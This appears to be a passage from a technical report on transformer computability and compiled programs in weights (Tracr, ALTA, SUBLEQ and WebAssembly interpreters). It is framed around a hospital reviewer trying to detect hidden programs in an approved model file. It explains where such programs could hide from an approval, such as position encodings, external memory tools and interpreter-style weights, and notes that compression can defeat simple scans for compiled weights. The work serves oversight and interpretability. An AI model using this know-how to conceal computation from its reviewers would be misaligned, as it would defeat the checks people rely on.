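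The 2024 paper also covers how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may generate. For an input of length *n*, about log *n* tokens add little, because a computer with logarithmic memory could store them all and redo each pass when needed. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a network therefore can't solve the directed-path problem in general unless NL equals L, the class of problems that an ordinary machine can solve with logarithmic memory. With one token per input symbol, the network can follow any finite automaton, including the one that tracks the shell game. If the number of tokens may grow as any fixed power of *n*, the network can solve every problem in P. It can't solve any others, because an ordinary computer could run all those passes in polynomial time.

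In both constructions, longer runs need more precise numbers. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) removes this requirement by simulating a Post machine, which reads from the front of a queue and writes to the back. The context window holds the last *s* tokens of the text and serves as the queue. At each step the oldest token drops out and a new one enters. The position encoding marks the oldest token with a 2, the newest with a 1 and all others with a 0, so a single hardmax head always selects the oldest. The feed-forward layer combines the symbol in the oldest token with the state in the newest and produces the next pair. One layer with one head is enough, and a machine with 1,024 states needs only 18 numbers per position.

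The price is speed. A queue can't step backwards, so moving the head one square left can mean passing the entire tape through the window. Simulating *t* steps on *s* cells takes on the order of *t* × *s* tokens. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, later spread the tape over many queues of increasing size, which reduces the factor *s* to

$$s^{\,6k/K}$$

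where *k* is the number of tapes and *K* is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. For the hospital's network *K* is 1,024, so with two tapes of 8,000 cells in total the factor is about 1.1. The construction rounds this up to 2, and constant factors come on top.

The first of these papers also shows that a fixed-size network with a window of *s* tokens can solve exactly the same problems as a Turing machine with about *s* cells of tape, provided there is no limit on how many tokens it generates. Some problems, such as Sokoban puzzles, need little tape but, as far as anyone knows, an enormous number of steps. A short window therefore limits a run's memory but does very little to limit the number of steps it can take.

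*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof of Turing-completeness for softmax attention, the kind real models use. The proof uses a transformer to simulate a counter machine, whose whole memory is a few whole numbers called counters. The machine can add fixed amounts to the counters and test whether they are zero. Each token records a change to the counters, so a counter is at zero when the increases and decreases in the text balance. Softmax attention can check this because it can compare how often different tokens have occurred.

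A counter machine has to store a whole tape as one number. Forty bits of tape can encode a number as large as about a trillion, and counting that high takes about a trillion tokens. At the hospital's rate of 20 million tokens a day, that would take 150 years. Brösamle and Eckstein note that this exponential slowdown also increases the precision the network needs, which grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps.

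The table compares how the constructions grow, ignoring constant factors. A run uses *t* steps and *s* cells of tape, while *T* and *S* are upper limits that the designer fixes when building the network.

| Construction | Attention | Depth | Width | Precision | Tokens | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues (2021) | hardmax | constant | constant | log *T* | *t* | *t* |
| Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) | hardmax | constant | constant | log *T* | *t* | *t* |
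| Li and Wang, one queue | hardmax | constant | constant | constant | *t* × *S* | *S* |
| Li and Wang, many queues | hardmax | constant | constant | constant | *t* × a small power of *S* | *S* |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | constant | constant | *T* | exponential in *t* | exponential in *t* |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, plain | softmax | log *T* | log *T* | log log *T* | *t* | *t* |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | softmax | log *S* | log *S* | log log *S* | *t* | *s* |

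Brösamle and Eckstein's networks are the closest to real ones, which also have many layers, wide residual streams and low precision. Only the attention shares in their networks need log log *T* bits, and the other numbers need fewer.

Another construction, by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues in 2024, simulates a circuit stored in the position encoding. A reviewer who treats that encoding as a harmless technical setting would miss the program.

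### One network for each length, or one for all lengths

In September 2026, Qiao and colleagues proved that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing-complete, even with chain of thought. This seems to contradict most of the table, but the two sides are proving different statements. For a Turing machine *M* and a length limit *N*, they are:

- For every *M* and every *N*, there is a network that agrees with *M* on all inputs up to length *N*.
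- For every *M*, there is one network that agrees with *M* on all inputs, whatever their length.

The order of "every" and "there is" changes the meaning of a claim. For example, for every number there is a larger one, but there is no single number larger than all the others. Most of the earlier constructions establish a claim of the form "for every X there is a Y". Qiao and colleagues refute the corresponding claim of the form "there is one Y for every X" for networks with finite precision.

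The proof works for any task whose answer keeps changing as part of the input repeats, such as the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1. A network with finite precision has only finitely many position encodings, so they repeat after some number of tokens. Softmax also adds one term for each earlier token, and a long enough input pushes the total beyond the largest number the format allows. With three decimal places and a maximum of 1,000, for example, just over a million terms of 0.001 are too many. In the proof's model of rounding, all of that attention head's shares then become zero. Past some length, adding another full cycle of "+ 1" doesn't change the output, so the network gives the same answer to two sums with different totals.

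With three decimal places and 32 layers, the proof may need up to 200 billion copies of "+ 1" before it guarantees a mistake, so it has no bearing on a text as short as a discharge letter.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, had made the same distinction in May. They call a collection of networks for growing lengths a scaling family and compare it to a circuit family, in which no single circuit is universal. They object to calling such a family Turing-complete because people deploy one network with one window. Kolaitis and Sengupta instead leave the context length out of the description of a transformer, much as the description of a finite automaton doesn't limit the length of the string it reads. The dispute is partly about whether a network with a longer window is still the same network.

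The one-queue construction of Li and Wang is harder to reconcile with the negative result, because its stored parameters stay the same at every length. However, its position encoding has to mark the token at the far end of the window, so the encoding formula contains the window length, and Li and Wang change the formula when the tape gets longer. They treat the position encoding as part of the architecture, while Qiao and colleagues hold it fixed along with everything else. Both theorems are correct. One set of weights can serve for all lengths, but only if someone adjusts the position formula and the window. An approval that fixes the weight hash and leaves those settings open therefore covers many different computations.

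Another reason the theorem doesn't apply to Jiang and colleagues' result is that their precision grows with the length of the run. Qiao and colleagues also have results for unlimited precision, which rely on the shrinking influence of a single token. A network that must prefer the right token by a fixed margin eventually fails on any task where changing one digit changes the answer. That argument requires attention scores to stay within fixed limits, but Jiang and colleagues multiply every score by log *n*. It is still unknown whether an ordinary transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing-complete without the margin requirement.

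They also prove that training has zero probability of producing a suitable network, under certain conditions on the training method and on how many ways the network may write out its working. This does not rule out a suitable network whose weights someone computed from a program.

### Memory outside the network

A fixed network with a fixed window and no other storage is a finite automaton. The hospital's window of 9,000 tokens has about $10^{45{,}965}$ possible contents, and the loop would have to repeat itself once it had gone through them all. That number is too large to matter in practice, but any computational power beyond a finite automaton's has to come from the surrounding software, which decides what goes into the window at each step. Cui and colleagues call this software the context manager and compare several kinds.

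| What the software does | Power of the whole system on inputs of any length |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary that fits into the window | Finite automaton |
| Removes one token from the front of a stored text and adds one at the back | Turing machine with tape in proportion to the input |
| Does the same but may add two tokens at the back | Any Turing machine |
| Lets the network read and write an external memory | Any Turing machine |

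In the second row, the window holds only the front of a longer text, and the rest is in a queue outside the network. Each step removes one token and adds one, so the queue never grows. If the network can add two tokens per step, the queue, and therefore the memory, can grow without limit. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024 that a window of two tokens is enough in both cases. The network can be tiny because it only has to turn each pair of tokens into one or two new ones.

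Schuurmans made the case for external memory in 2023 with an experiment. According to Cui and colleagues, it showed that an existing language model could carry out every single-step operation of a Turing-complete language when that memory held the data. The experiment gave evidence about one trained model but did not prove how a transformer performs these operations. Later work has supplied that proof with explicit constructions, including one by Chen and Liu in 2026.

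Qiao and colleagues add a construction that resembles today's agents. One transformer decides whether to continue, a second carries out the next step, and simple tools move text in and out of a memory. For the machine that rewrites "ab", the memory would hold the tape, the state and the head position. Each cycle would read the symbol under the head, apply one rule and save the result. If the Turing machine takes T steps, the agent runs for at most T + 1 cycles. Its transformers have constant depth, and its memory grows in proportion to the input and the number of steps. The tools run in linear time and are the same for every Turing machine, so all the programming is in the weights.

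Those tools are the worrying part for a reviewer because a notes file, combined with software that only copies text, looks far more harmless than a Python interpreter but has the same theoretical power.

Qiao and colleagues also tested trained models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions containing 1 to 30 operators. In one setting, the model answered in a single response. In the other, a model chose the next operation, a model computed it, and software wrote the result back into the expression. With 30 operators, the second setting was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. Over all expressions, GLM4.5-air's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while failures of format or length rose from 11 to 90. These figures measure reliability, because expressions with 30 operators are far too short for the impossibility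 theorem to apply. The mistakes in the single-response setting are better explained by the model's training.

Memory can also be plain text. In summarised chain of thought, the model works for a while, writes a summary, and starts again with only the summary in its context window. Coding tools such as Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Claude Code have a command that does something similar. For the run on "aab", a summary after step 3 would contain the tape "aab", a mark on cell 1 and the state *fix*, which is everything the machine needs to continue.

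Brösamle and Eckstein proved that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine this way with a context proportional to the tape it uses, however long it runs. The network uses most of its tokens to copy the tape if it summarizes too often, but the context grows if the summaries are too far apart. Making each segment's working about as long as the summary it started from avoids both problems.

Cui and colleagues' first row, where summaries yield only a finite automaton, assumes a fixed window. Brösamle and Eckstein let the window grow with the length of the tape, and the depth and width with its logarithm. This is the same difference between requiring one model to handle every tape length and allowing a different model for each length. With a fixed window of thousands of tokens, the finite automaton can still do a great deal.

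They tested the idea by training small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on hard Sudokus. With summaries, a six-layer model learned the algorithm well. Without summaries, a model of the same size did badly on puzzles whose working approached 16,384 tokens. Increasing the model to eight layers fixed this, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made no visible difference. These results agree with their theory that longer contexts need a larger network but barely any more precision, though they cover only one task.

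A larger model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which took between one and nine million tokens. Unlike the theorems, this result comes from a network trained in the ordinary way, which ran an exact algorithm for millions of steps while keeping only a small context.

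The hospital's ban on carrying anything over from one letter to the next would prevent a run like this, but its limit of 8,000 input tokens would not.

### Precision and the length of real runs

Every real run has limited time and memory, so no deployed model is Turing-complete in the strict sense, and neither is any laptop. Whether a particular computation could fit into a request depends on the size of the network, the number of tokens and the memory the software provides, so a reviewer can't settle the question by asking whether the model is Turing-complete.

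A reviewer may not be able to rely on 16-bit rounding to prevent a long exact calculation. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that rounding can break older constructions at short context lengths, even with 32 bits, but they argue that bfloat16, a 16-bit format, is enough for their own construction at contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. This figure is close to the limit of the format's range, since attention spread evenly over *n* tokens gives each a weight of 1/*n*, and the smallest numbers that bfloat16 represents at full precision are about $10^{-38}$.

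Such a context would need a larger network, because positions up to $10^{38}$ take 127 bits, which means about 500 layers by the earlier rough count. The hospital's network has only 32 blocks, so its depth would limit a program long before its precision did. The bfloat16 entry in the request therefore gives the reviewer no protection against a program designed for that format.

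## Compiling a known program into weights

To test whether an inspection tool can detect a program in a weight file, a reviewer needs files whose program is already known. Trained networks are poorly suited to this because nobody has a listing of what they compute. It is easier to start with a program and calculate weights that carry it out. The result is called a compiled transformer, and researchers have had a general tool for making small ones since 2023.

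### RASP, a language for writing transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), a programming language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. In RASP, a sequence operation, or s-op, is a function that returns a sequence with one entry per input position. A selector is a function that returns a square grid of true-or-false values, with one row and one column per position.

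| RASP operation | Example on the input "hey" | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens` and `indices`, the built-in s-ops | h, e, y and 0, 1, 2 | Token and position embeddings |
| Elementwise operation | `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3 | Feed-forward layer |
| `select`, which compares two s-ops at every pair of positions | `select(indices, indices, <)` marks, for each position, all the positions before it | Queries and keys of an attention head |
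| `aggregate`, which averages the marked entries of an s-op | With the selector above and `indices + 1`, the result is 0, 1, 1.5 | Weighted average of the values |

In the last row, the third position averages the entries 1 and 2 from the positions before it, which gives 1.5. The first position has nothing before it, so it defaults to 0.

RASP has the same restrictions as a forward pass. Information can move between positions only through `aggregate`, and a program can't contain a loop whose length depends on the input. Each aggregation becomes an attention head in a layer after those that compute its inputs, so a programmer can work out how many layers a program needs. To reverse a text, for example, each position has to fetch the token equally far from the other end, which requires knowing the text's length *n*. The program gets the length by averaging a sequence that has a 1 at the first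 position and 0 everywhere else, since that average is 1/*n*. One head computes this average, and a head in the next layer fetches the token. When Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to reverse texts, a two-layer model reached 99.9% accuracy and a one-layer model reached 23.1%.

Their software produced a plan of heads and layers but no weights.

### Tracr's six steps

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, added the missing part, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a decoder-only transformer. One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", counting the current one:

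```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles it as follows.

1. It traces the program into a graph. `tokens` and `indices` are the starting points, `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`.
2. It lists every value each s-op could take. `is_x` is 0 or 1. With at most four tokens, `frac_prevs` has seven possible values (0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1). The list has to be finite, so the user must fix the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance.
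3. It translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become feed-forward layers, which act as lookup tables when the values are categories. A selector and its aggregation become an attention head.
4. It assigns these components to layers, using the longest path from the input to each node. The method is a rule of thumb and sometimes uses more layers than necessary.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and stacks the components into a model.
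6. It writes out the weight matrices in the format of a standard transformer and works out the model's width and depth from their sizes.

From step 3 to step 5, the components are in an intermediate language called Craft, which is comparable to assembly language in an ordinary compiler. DeepMind's documentation for Tracr describes Craft as linear algebra on named subspaces. The definition of an attention head can therefore refer to `is_x` by name before the compiler assigns it a column in the final matrices.

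A variable can be encoded as categorical or numerical. A categorical variable has one direction for each possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable has a single direction that holds the number itself, and averages require this encoding.

### The example on five tokens

Lindner and colleagues run the compiled program on the sequence BOS, x, a, c, x, where BOS is a special token marking the beginning of the sequence. The residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input: one for each possible token, one for each possible position and one that is always 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs` and start at 0.

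The first feed-forward layer needs only one hidden unit to compute `is_x`. The unit reads the value along the direction for the token "x" and adds it to the `is_x` direction, which then holds 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 across the five positions.

An attention head does the rest. For a query at letter *i* and a key at letter *j*, counting from 0, its scores before the softmax are

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } j \le i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{i,\mathrm{BOS}} = 50.$$

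The factor of 100 makes the softmax behave almost exactly like a true-or-false selector. A RASP selector can select nothing, but a real head must attend to something because softmax shares always add up to one, so BOS is included. Its score is halfway between those of selected and unselected letters, so it receives the attention only when no letter qualifies. Here its share at the first "x" is about 2 × 10⁻²², which the table rounds to zero.

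| Query | BOS | x | a | c | x | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each row shows how much weight the head gives each position when it averages `is_x`. In the last row, two of the four letters are "x", so the average is 2/4. The head writes the result into the `frac_prevs` direction, and the output step reads it from there.

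The program needs one feed-forward layer followed by one attention layer, but a transformer block has them in the opposite order. Tracr therefore produces two blocks, in which the first attention layer and the last feed-forward layer do nothing. The attention head's query-key matrix has 14 × 14 = 196 entries. The four letters need ten entries equal to 100 and one equal to 50. The matrix that carries values to the output is the same size and needs only one nonzero entry.

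As in the early Turing-machine proofs, this equal-weight average needs more precision as the text gets longer.

Tracr can also compile programs that count exactly. An attention head always selects BOS along with *w* other positions and averages a sequence that is 1 at BOS and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/(1 + *w*). A feed-forward layer then converts this average into *w*. Sorting a list without duplicates takes one such count and one more head. The count gives the number of smaller entries for each entry, and the second head moves the entry to the position with that number, starting from 0. For the list 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the sorted list is 1, 2, 3.

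### What Tracr cannot compile

Compiled models have no layer normalisation, the step in real transformers that rescales the numbers at each position. Layer normalisation would change the 1 in `is_x` by an amount that depends on everything else at the same position. Tracr also relies on biases in the feed-forward layers and on absolute position embeddings. *A CPU Inside an LLM*, whose compiler targets pretrained models, points out that current models often have neither. The hospital's inference code would probably not run a Tracr model correctly, even if the matrices had the right shapes.

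RASP lets a programmer combine two selectors with "and" or "or", but this is hard to implement in attention. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 where both selectors apply, 1 where only one does and 0 elsewhere. For "and", BOS gets a score of 1.5, and after scaling by 100 only the positions with a 2 receive attention. For "or", positions with a 1 or a 2 should receive equal attention, but scaling gives nearly all of it to the 2s. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the selectors' inputs occupy separate directions, no choice of matrix fixes this except in special cases. They instead merge the two variables into one that has a value for every pair, so two variables with 100 values each need 10,000 directions instead of 200.

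Even without such pairs, Tracr's models are bulky because Tracr reserves directions for each variable in every layer, including layers that don't use the variable. Using one direction per position would take 8,000 directions for the hospital's longest input, almost twice the width of the hospital's network. Tracr also fixes the model's depth when it compiles the program, and the attention patterns are all-or-nothing.

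Some RASP programs also don't convert to equivalent weights when compiled. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) checked for this when they assembled the 121 programs in *TracrBench*, whose largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. They ran each program on 1,000 inputs, used Tracr's own validator to catch programs that don't convert correctly, and then ran the compiled transformer on the same inputs. A reviewer who builds test files should do the same checks, because a file can't serve as an answer key if its weights compute something different from its source code.

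Compilation is limited most by what people can write down as a program. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and Lindner and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would compile one. More recent evidence supports this view. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of small networks directly, without running any code. It did well at the video game Breakout, where a short rule (work out where the ball will land and move there) is enough. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged only 49.6% accuracy, against 96.7% for a trained network of the same shape.

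### Loops in ALTA

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language and compiler that allow loops. The compiler produces a transformer whose layers all share the same weights, so one block can run as many times as the program requires. A program can also include a halting condition, which makes the number of layers depend on the input.

Their introductory example finds whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each position stores its own bit in a variable called `parity` and has a flag, `done`, which is set only at the first position to begin with. In every layer, one attention head fetches `parity` from the position to the left and another fetches `done`. If the left neighbour is done and the current position isn't, the feed-forward layer flips `parity` if the neighbour's `parity` is 1, and sets `done`. On the input 1, 0, 1 this gives:

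| | `parity` | `done` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| After one layer | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| After two layers | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The final 0 means the number of ones is even. A row of *N* bits takes *N* − 1 layers. An ordinary transformer can run the same loop if each of its blocks contains a copy of the weights, but its depth limits the length of the row. The hospital's 32 blocks could handle at most 33 bits.

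For a network with shared layers, "one block" in the architecture line of a request would give almost no indication of the amount of work. The approval would also need a maximum number of repetitions, since the token limit applies to forward passes, not to the layers run within each pass.

ALTA also produces much smaller feed-forward layers than Tracr. For a function with several inputs, Tracr builds a table with an entry for every combination of their values, while ALTA uses one hidden unit for each rule that changes something. To check whether an eight-letter string is in a list of 100 words, a full table needs 26⁸, or about 209 billion, entries, whereas ALTA needs 100 rules. The largest program that Shaw and colleagues describe solves SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, yet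 the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units. In exchange, it needs more layers, up to 512 for the longest commands.

Like Tracr, ALTA leaves out layer normalisation and has little support for numerical calculation or for probabilities over the next token, but its loops let it compile an interpreter for SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. Other compilers start from different languages. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) compiles lists of condition-and-action rules into an attention-only transformer and proves that the rule language can express any Turing machine. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) and the code of Brösamle and Eckstein compile Turing machines directly.

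### How compiled weights differ from learned ones

Compiled weights are easy to recognise. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) plots the weights of one feed-forward matrix from three transformers that all compute `frac_prevs`. Most weights in the Tracr version are exactly zero, while gradient descent spreads them over a continuous range. Tracr also never uses superposition, in which a trained network stores more variables than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Each direction in a compiled model has one meaning, and the compiler can print a label for it.

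The networks that language models write by hand have similar traits. Goworek and colleagues compared two of them with a network that the original MIT experimenters had trained by reinforcement learning to play the same game. These are small feed-forward networks rather than transformers.

| | Written by GPT-6 Astra | Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that are not zero | 4% | 6% | nearly all |
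| Median size of those weights | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | 108 | below 9 |

The large weights turn the units into on/off switches, much as Tracr's factor of 100 turns softmax into a selector.

A reviewer could easily scan a file for blocks of zeros and unusually large numbers, and any match would deserve an explanation. A clean scan would be little evidence that the file contains no compiled program, because these traits come from how the compiler lays out its variables and the program doesn't depend on them. Lindner and colleagues showed this by training a single matrix that compresses a compiled model's residual stream into fewer directions. The `frac_prevs` model worked as well with 6 directions as with 14. The compressed version dropped the tokens that the program never uses and let the position directions overlap.

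Compression can also change the program. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would be a match. The original encoded each number's destination using a separate direction for each place, while the compressed model apparently encoded it as a single value. The source code therefore no longer reliably described how the model worked.

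Trained networks also often use different algorithms. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had RASP programs, and the learned attention clearly matched the program's on one. A transformer trained to sort used one layer fewer than the RASP solution, apparently by counting how often each letter occurred. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on parity with enough layers to learn the step-by-step loop, but the transformers behaved as if they counted all the ones at once, and failed when an input had more ones than any training example.

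### What a good score on compiled networks is worth

Compiled networks are too easy a test for some inspection methods, because a perfect score can't show how much better one good method is than another. The method in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gets a perfect score at identifying the attention heads that matter in four Tracr models, including `frac_prevs`.

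Gupta and colleagues therefore use compiled models as templates for more realistic ones. They train a new transformer, with ordinary-looking weights, to match the compiled model's answers and internal steps. To check an internal step, they run the network on one input but replace one component's output with its output on another input. Suppose they run the network on "xacx" but take the first feed-forward layer's output from "aaca". Then `is_x` is 0 everywhere, so the new network should answer 0 at every position, as the compiled one would. The training also penalises the network if replacing the output of a component outside the program changes the answer.

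On 16 of these models, ACDC, a method that tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed another method called subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which included some Tracr models, had found the two about equally good. But the realistic models have unusually small gradients, which may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also reports that after retraining, 21 of 30 new candidates no longer behaved like their source programs on fresh inputs.

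Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that works on trained transformers should also work on Tracr's simpler compiled ones, so failure on compiled models rules a method out. Success proves little, in their view, because a method that works on compiled models may not work on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues also treat success as a minimum bar, but they are less sure that failure rules a method out, since the method might depend on features that only trained networks have. Their caution seems right given the trouble with small gradients, so a reviewer should find out why a tool failed before discarding it.

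Methods that work on networks with known programs sometimes also work on pretrained language models. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a score from 0 to 1 for whether two networks use the same algorithm. They calibrated it on six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, with 100 retrained variants of each. Four of the programs sort the list and two look for duplicates. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-checking ones, although all the networks give nearly the same answers. They then applied the score to pretrained language models on a task of completing sentences with the right name. It separated the GPT-2 models from the Pythia models, and earlier research had found that these two families use different mechanisms.

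In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 84 of the retrained models and asked what each relevant component did. The best agent chose the right type of role for 79% of components, and another described the overall task correctly in 83% of cases. Tracr can also generate many pairs of programs and weights for training a decompiler (*Decompiling Tracr Transformers*).

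Khan and colleagues told the agents which components mattered, about two per model on average, and each model performed a single small task. The hospital's reviewer would not have that help and would first have to find the program, which would share 7.5 billion weights with a working language model. Compilers that write into pretrained models could produce test files for that search, and the results could be checked against the program that was added.

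## Telling a fixed program from an interpreter

Tracr's `frac_prevs` model computes only the fraction of letters so far that are "x", whatever text it receives. The SUBLEQ interpreter that Shaw and colleagues compiled with ALTA also has fixed weights, but it could sort a list on one run and test encryption keys on the next if its input contained programs for those tasks.

A weight hash identifies both files equally well. For `frac_prevs` it also settles what a run will compute, but for the interpreter it settles only which machine will do the computing. In symbols, a network with weights $W$ computes some function $F_W$ of its input. The network is a fixed program if $F_W(x) = f(x)$ for one known function $f$, and an interpreter if

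$$F_W(p, x) = p(x)$$

for every program $p$ in some language. Strictly speaking, an interpreter is a fixed function too, since the same $p$ and $x$ always give the same result. But an approval covers a kind of work, such as summarising letters, and with an interpreter the kind of work depends on whoever writes $p$.

### A one-instruction computer in a loop

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) worked out the weights of a transformer that behaves like a small processor. Its only instruction is SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". Each instruction contains three addresses, *a*, *b* and *c*. The machine subtracts the number at *a* from the number at *b* and stores the result at *b*. If the result is zero or less, it jumps to instruction *c*, and otherwise it continues with the next instruction. Programmers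 can write any program with SUBLEQ alone, but the programs are usually long.

The network's input is a grid with one column per position. Some columns hold the program's instructions, some hold its data, and the rest are a scratchpad for intermediate results. In *Can You Train a Computer?*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the co-authors, explains that the first layer uses attention to fetch the instruction that the program counter points to, and the second fetches the two numbers to subtract. The middle layers subtract them and write the result back to memory, and the final layers choose the next instruction. The software then feeds the whole grid back in as the next input. In the decoding loop, by contrast, each pass only adds a token and leaves the earlier text unchanged.

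Suppose the memory holds *x* = 3, *y* = 5 and *z* = 0. Two instructions add *x* to *y*:

| Pass | Instruction | Calculation | *x*, *y*, *z* afterwards | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: *x*, *z*, 2 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 3, 5, −3 | 2, by a jump |
| 2 | 2: *z*, *y*, 3 | 5 − (−3) = 8 | 3, 8, −3 | 3, the next in line |

If the input instead contains the single instruction *x*, *y*, 2, the same weights compute 5 − 3 = 2. Their hash is the same whether the network adds or subtracts.

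Nine layers with two heads each are enough. The depth depends on what one instruction requires, so a longer program needs more columns and passes but not more layers. Giannou and colleagues also designed a more general instruction that can apply other functions, such as matrix multiplication, in place of subtraction. With it, 13-layer networks can invert matrices or run stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

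This last example weakens the earlier check that the hospital's code has no training routines. The gradient-descent construction stores a second network's weights as data in the input grid and trains them using only forward passes. The absence of training code therefore rules out training the approved network, but not training another network inside its input. Training the second network requires software that feeds the whole grid back into the approved network after each pass, which the reviewer can look for in the code. The hospital's decoding loop feeds back only tokens.

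### A WebAssembly interpreter in the decoding loop

Christos Tzamos and others at the AI company Percepta built a WebAssembly interpreter that runs by generating tokens, like any language model. They described it in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Percepta's *Field Notes*, March 2026). Compilers can translate C programs into WebAssembly, so an ordinary C program can become a prompt.

The network has 7 layers, a width of 36 and 18 attention heads, so each head's keys and queries are two numbers long. Its code is a short listing in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and contains no reference to WebAssembly. Based on the sizes in the listing, the network has about 64,000 weights, excluding its token tables, compared with 7.5 billion in the hospital's file. Percepta reports that the network runs at more than 30,000 tokens a second on a CPU.

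The prompt for adding 3 and 5 contains four instructions, and the network generates a trace of the run. The four pairs of digits are the bytes of a 32-bit number, lowest byte first.

| Program in the prompt | Trace that the network generates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `i32.const 03 00 00 00` | `03 00 00 00 commit(+1,sts=1,bt=0)` | Puts 3 on the stack |
| `i32.const 05 00 00 00` | `05 00 00 00 commit(+1,sts=1,bt=0)` | Puts 5 on top of it |
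| `i32.add 00 00 00 00` | `08 00 00 00 commit(-1,sts=1,bt=0)` | Replaces both with 8 |
| `output 00 00 00 00` | `out(08)`, then `halt` | Outputs 8 and stops |

A stack is a list of numbers in which the last one added is the first one removed. As in the Turing-machine constructions, the network works out the stack's current state from the record of earlier steps instead of storing it. Each +1 or −1 in the trace is a change in the stack's height, and an attention head can sum these changes by averaging them and multiplying by the number of tokens. Before the program's addition step, the total is 2, so the network has to fetch the values in slots 2 and 1, counting from 1.

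A lookup of this kind needs only two numbers per key. When the network writes to slot *j*, the key is (2*j*, *j*²). To read slot *i*, the query is (*i*, −1), and the score is

$$(i,\,-1)\cdot(2j,\; j^2) = 2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2.$$

The last form shows that the score is highest when *j* equals *i*. For *i* = 3, the scores are 8 at *j* = 2, 9 at *j* = 3 and 8 at *j* = 4. The post prints the query as (*i*, 1), which must be a sign error. With +1, the scores would be 16, 27 and 40, so the head would always read the highest-numbered slot. The minus sign can go in the key instead, as (2*j*, −*j*²).

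A working interpreter needs a way to read the latest value written to a slot, which the formula leaves out. Slot 1 first receives a 3 and then, after the addition, an 8. Both records have the same key, and the post's version of hardmax attention averages ties, so a later read would return 5.5. One solution is to add to the score a small term that grows with each token. The term has to stay below 1 over the whole run, because the correct slot's score is exactly 1 higher than its neighbours' scores.

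The other gap is between hardmax attention and the softmax attention function in the PyTorch listing. With keys for only slots 2, 3 and 4, softmax would give slot 3 about half the weight. Multiplying the query by 100 would give slot 3 almost all of it. Tracr uses a factor of 100 in much the same way.

The squares also quickly outgrow the precision of the number format. In bfloat16, 17² = 289 rounds to 288, so a query for slot 16 scores 256 at both slot 16 and slot 17 and returns a mixture of the two. With 32-bit numbers, the first such tie comes at slot 4,096. This encoding would fail after very few slots in the hospital's 16-bit format, but a designer could use binary addresses instead, as Brösamle and Eckstein do.

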